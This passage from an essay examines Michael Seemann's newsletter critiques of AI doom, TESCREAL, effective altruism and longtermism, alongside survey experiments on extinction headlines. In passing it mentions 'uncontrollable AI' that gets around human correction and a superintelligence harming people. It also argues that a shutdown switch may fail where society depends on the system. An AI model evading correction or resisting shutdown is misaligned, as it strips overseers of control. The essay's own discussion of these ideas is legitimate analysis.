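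Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If fear of extinction reduces other fears, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses lower than the control group did. The table compares the two groups. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

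| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Likelihood, second experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact, second experiment | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Capability, third experiment | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
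| Likelihood, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, third experiment | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction that would support the distraction claim. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But participants still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and reading about extinction made them, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms.

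This is strong evidence against the idea that one fear drives out another in a reader's mind, at least in the minutes after reading. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers equally high, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Lins Costa, drawing on work by Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, describes a narrowing of this kind in AI safety research. An influential 2016 paper, with Dario Amodei as first author, defined the field's problem as accidents in machine-learning systems and left privacy, fairness and military uses to others. That shows a division of labour, but showing distraction would require evidence that work on those other subjects lost money or people as a result.

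In No 51, Seemann himself quoted evidence that points the other way. The Associated Press had reported that the US Commerce Department's technical standards agency deleted mentions of fairness, safety and "responsible AI" from an appeal to outside researchers, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. The government's change was a setback both for people who study discrimination by algorithms and for people who study dangerous AI.

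## What does he make of effective altruism and longtermism, and how does he compare with other critics?

Seemann does not name effective altruism, longtermism, Bostrom or Yudkowsky in *Krasse Links* No 74 and 75, from late 2025, or in No 93 and 94, from November 2026, although he writes there at length about intelligence, value and decisions over life and death. But his attack on the idea of intelligence behind AGI is close to that of the best-known critics of both movements.

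### Intelligence as a ladder

In No 74, Seemann argues that AGI cannot exist in the form that people he calls cognitivists imagine. He says they think reasoning happens inside a single mind and language only transmits the results. He dates their victory to the mid-1990s, when the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* popularised the ideas of the linguist Noam Chomsky. If intelligence is something a mind contains, minds can be ranked by how much they have, on a scale that can run from the amoeba past Albert Einstein to a machine.

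Seemann treats intelligence as a relation between a system and its surroundings. He illustrates this with an imaginary quarrel in which he boasts to his dog, Cobi, that people have the word "tree". Cobi replies that trees are not a species, and that he could always smell the difference between spruce, beech and oak where people saw only wood. On this view, a system becomes more intelligent by making new and better distinctions, and there is no general quantity of "cognition" to increase.

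This is a good objection to the assumption that more computing power improves every ability at once, but a poor one to AI doom, which does not require a machine that is better at everything. In 2022 the German writer Karl von Wendt, who publishes thrillers as Karl Olsberg, proposed talking about uncontrollable AI instead of AGI. He meant a system that can get around whatever people do to correct its decisions or limit its influence. Seemann's argument in No 74 does not apply to such a system.

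Seemann also says that the ladder benefits rich people, racists and sexists. Anyone who believes that a person's place in society reflects their power to act, and that this power reflects their intelligence, can treat wealth as proof of merit. He thinks instead that people can do a lot because of their place in society.

His example is Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, who paid for research on the mind and introduced scientists to billionaires. Epstein gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $300,000 in 2013 and 2014 to support the German AI researcher Joscha Bach. Seemann quotes a *Boston Globe* report on emails in which Bach told Epstein that Black children in the United States lag behind white children in cognitive development and never catch up. Seemann adds that Epstein's influence on the field came late and that nobody should overrate it. One researcher's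 emails do not show that the concept of intelligence requires such views about race, since an engineer can measure a machine's performance without ranking human beings.

### TESCREAL and its critics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, draw a much broader connection between AGI and the ranking of people. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts that in 2024 they traced the pursuit of AGI to seven interlocking ideologies, which they called TESCREAL after their initials. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. According to Asterisk's critical reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, extropians want to settle space and create posthuman minds, and cosmism is nearly a synonym for extropianism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The rationalists are the community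 Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace this family back to early twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to breed better people, transhumanists kept the aim but replaced breeding with technology, and some of their successors now hope to build a better being outright. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres follow movements, donors and members, whereas Seemann follows one concept through cognitive science, but all three trace their subject back to old rankings of human worth.

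The label groups bitter opponents together. In *Krasse Links No 83*, Seemann wrote that Palantir's manifesto was perhaps the clearest statement of the tech-fascist programme apart from the one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas that he thinks have demoralised society, so someone Seemann counts among the tech fascists opposes the idea of AI doom. Gebru and Torres can rightly answer that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AGI to decide humanity's fate. But the two men disagree about whether anyone should build it, which is the question a government has to answer.

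*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the origins of Gebru and Torres's ideas, as they do with their opponents'. It argues that almost everything they write about TESCREAL echoes theological and ideological debates about determinism from the early and middle twentieth century. If a belief's origins could discredit it, both sides would be discredited. But origins matter only where an argument still needs the old assumption. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, was a eugenicist, and nobody gives up his methods for that reason. Similarly, Carlsmith's six steps towards catastrophe contain nothing about the relative worth of people. Seemann's criticism is stronger in this respect, because it concerns an assumption that some builders of AGI still make.

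Much of what German readers could learn about longtermism came from critics. Menhard (2023), in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, interviewed Torres for the news site netzpolitik.org on 30 April, a month before the one-sentence statement on extinction. A longer article, heise online's *Missing Link*, reports both the charges against longtermists and the defence that they are trying to tackle humanity's greatest problems rationally. It also describes effective altruism as a movement that grew up mainly in Silicon Valley from the early 2000s and attracted Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. The place and date are wrong, since the movement took shape in Oxford around 2009, and the description makes it hard to tell the founders' views from those of rich men who took an interest later.

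Ostermayer (2025) avoids this problem in *Glaube an Technik die Besiedlung des Mars und Longtermism als regressive Krisenbearbeitung*. The article interprets right-wing libertarian billionaires' plans for Mars as a regressive way of coping with the climate crisis. Ostermayer states that these men do not form a clearly defined movement with a single ideology, and therefore describes a social type, the "post-heroic hero", instead.

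Bach's emails came up again in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, the annual gathering of German hackers. The organisers had accepted a talk by him, then cancelled it. Participants in a workshop there, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology*, used the affair to discuss how TESCREAL relates to the libertarian right. Seemann had read the same emails as a symptom of cognitivism, without relying on the TESCREAL label.

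### Can a formula decide over lives?

The moral philosopher Alice Crary objects to the ethics itself. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes effective altruism as a philanthropic programme inspired by utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The movement's early causes included factory farming, and its groups came to direct more than $400 million a year. In a 2021 essay, Crary argued that effective altruists try to judge the world from no particular standpoint and to count welfare in units. Such a count can easily include lives saved per dollar, but it makes attempts to change institutions look like poor investments because nobody can forecast their results.

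*Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, likewise does not object to long-term thinking as such. It criticises the ideas behind longtermism, especially what they imply for systemic problems and climate change. The essay also states that the Centre for Effective Altruism had secured $46 billion. That figure was an estimate of what donors had pledged to the whole movement, and a large part of it was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished in November 2022. At $400 million a year, $46 billion would have lasted 115 years, so the two figures give very different impressions of the movement's power.

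Seemann comes closest to Crary's objection in No 94, when he discusses Eyal Weizman's article on Israel's targeting systems. Weizman describes how Daniel Reisner, then the army's chief legal adviser, spent six weeks working out when assassinations would be legal. The laws of war require civilian deaths to be proportionate to military gain, but Reisner complained that they provide no equation or exchange rate for weighing one against the other.

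Weizman also describes how, before the bombing of Baghdad in 2003, the Pentagon ordered planners to keep expected civilian deaths below thirty per strike. If the software estimated more than 29, the analyst Marc Garlasco recalled, they changed the angle, fuse or size of the bomb until the estimate was about 25. If that failed, the strike needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. Such a limit can save lives, but it also means that nobody has to justify 25 expected deaths. Seemann concludes that people should replace such algorithms with a simple and morally clear "no".

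An effective altruist could agree with him about these cases. MacAskill has warned that calculations which justify harming somebody for a greater good are almost never right in practice. Saying "no" also helps only where people can refuse to act. They can refuse to kill a family to reach one low-ranking fighter, but a charity with a thousand malaria nets and requests from ten villages has to choose who gets them, even if it declines to compare the villages.

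Seemann also accepts some uses of expected values. His formula for everyday risk uses them to describe how people choose, and he objects when an institution uses a formula in place of people's own choices. That objection does not apply to much of effective altruism, since a donor who reads a cost estimate and then decides remains responsible for the decision.

In No 93, Seemann rests the benefit in his formula on the claim that only human beings really feel value. A language model's output, he writes, is a success only if it opens up something further for a person. Effective altruists include animals as well, and Seemann's own account of evolution in No 74 supports them. There he imagines an amoeba storing copies of its reactions to danger and food, and treats these copies as both a first kind of emotion and a way of valuing what might come next. It is hard to see why a pig should feel no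 value if an amoeba has the beginnings of it.

Seemann's restriction does not exclude future people, who will also feel value, so it does not rebut Bostrom's arithmetic. It would count against Bostrom's still larger estimates, which include minds simulated on computers, only if such minds could not feel anything. Seemann's remarks about today's language models do not establish that for every possible machine.

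### Long-term harm and the way back

A critic of longtermism can still care about the long term. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to framing them all around AGI. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism only in its strong form, which gives the probability of extinction more weight than a new hospital. People who hold a weaker form, in which the far future is one of several main priorities, can still choose to build the hospital.

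AlgorithmWatch also criticises technological determinism, in this case the belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone decides. Its examples include Sam Altman's declaration that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and an estimate by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. The second example is weaker, because a person can think this growth is fast and also think governments could stop it.

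Seemann has a useful explanation of how inevitability comes about, though he does not apply it to AGI. In No 93, he borrows the political theorist David Singh Grewal's idea that a standard becomes "inevitable" once everybody expects everybody else to use it. Alternatives may still exist, but they become hard to choose when most people believe there are none. The race to AGI could work the same way. A laboratory that thinks its rivals will build AGI anyway has a reason to hurry, and its hurry confirms the rivals' belief that it will build AGI too.

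He also worries about lasting losses. In No 75, he discussed an essay by the AI researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison on knowledge that language models hardly contain. About 7.5 per cent of the world's people speak Hindi, but it makes up only 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, one of the largest public sources of training data. Models also repeat the most common ideas more often than the data would justify, people publish the results, and later models learn from them. Seemann calls this an impoverishment of meaning on a global scale. MacAskill, writing as a longtermist, has a similar fear that AI could lock in one set of values for a very long time. Neither concern depends on AI turning against its makers.

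Seemann's darkest forecast is about people whom the economy no longer needs. In No 83, he discussed the economist Alex Imas, who expects automated goods to become cheap and spending to shift towards work in which human presence matters, such as care, teaching and live performance. Seemann doubts that goods will become so abundant, because production also depends on raw materials and fragile supply chains. He expects a few people to earn enormous sums for attention that nobody can replace, while most carers and artists barely get by. He suspects that everyone else will be left with cheap machine-made content, at least as long as they are not in the way of a data centre. This resembles Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that a superintelligence might kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms, except that Seemann's concern is with the owners of the machines,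 who have another use for the land.

The critics want different remedies. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems for defined purposes, which can be tested, instead of one machine for everything. Crary hopes that movements will change institutions. Seemann wants people to be able to do without the system, and in No 93 he repeats a definition of sovereignty as not having to take a path.

The US government sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court, because of his work on Gaza, and Seemann described the consequences in No 74. Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts. Expedia cancels his bookings, even for hotels in France, and he cannot use American payment cards. Seemann called the dependence on American technology companies a ticking time bomb. His argument doesn't depend on a theory about how much future people count, or on whether anybody builds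 a superintelligence. While Crary, Gebru and Torres mainly examine what the people behind AGI believe, Seemann is more interested in what everyone else could still do if those people cut them off.

This way of thinking also matters to the question of AI doom, more than he acknowledges. People can switch off a dangerous system only if they can bear to lose what it does for them. If hospitals, banks and armies have forgotten every other way of working, the off switch may be useless even if it works and the machine doesn't resist, because the *Fallhöhe* is too great.
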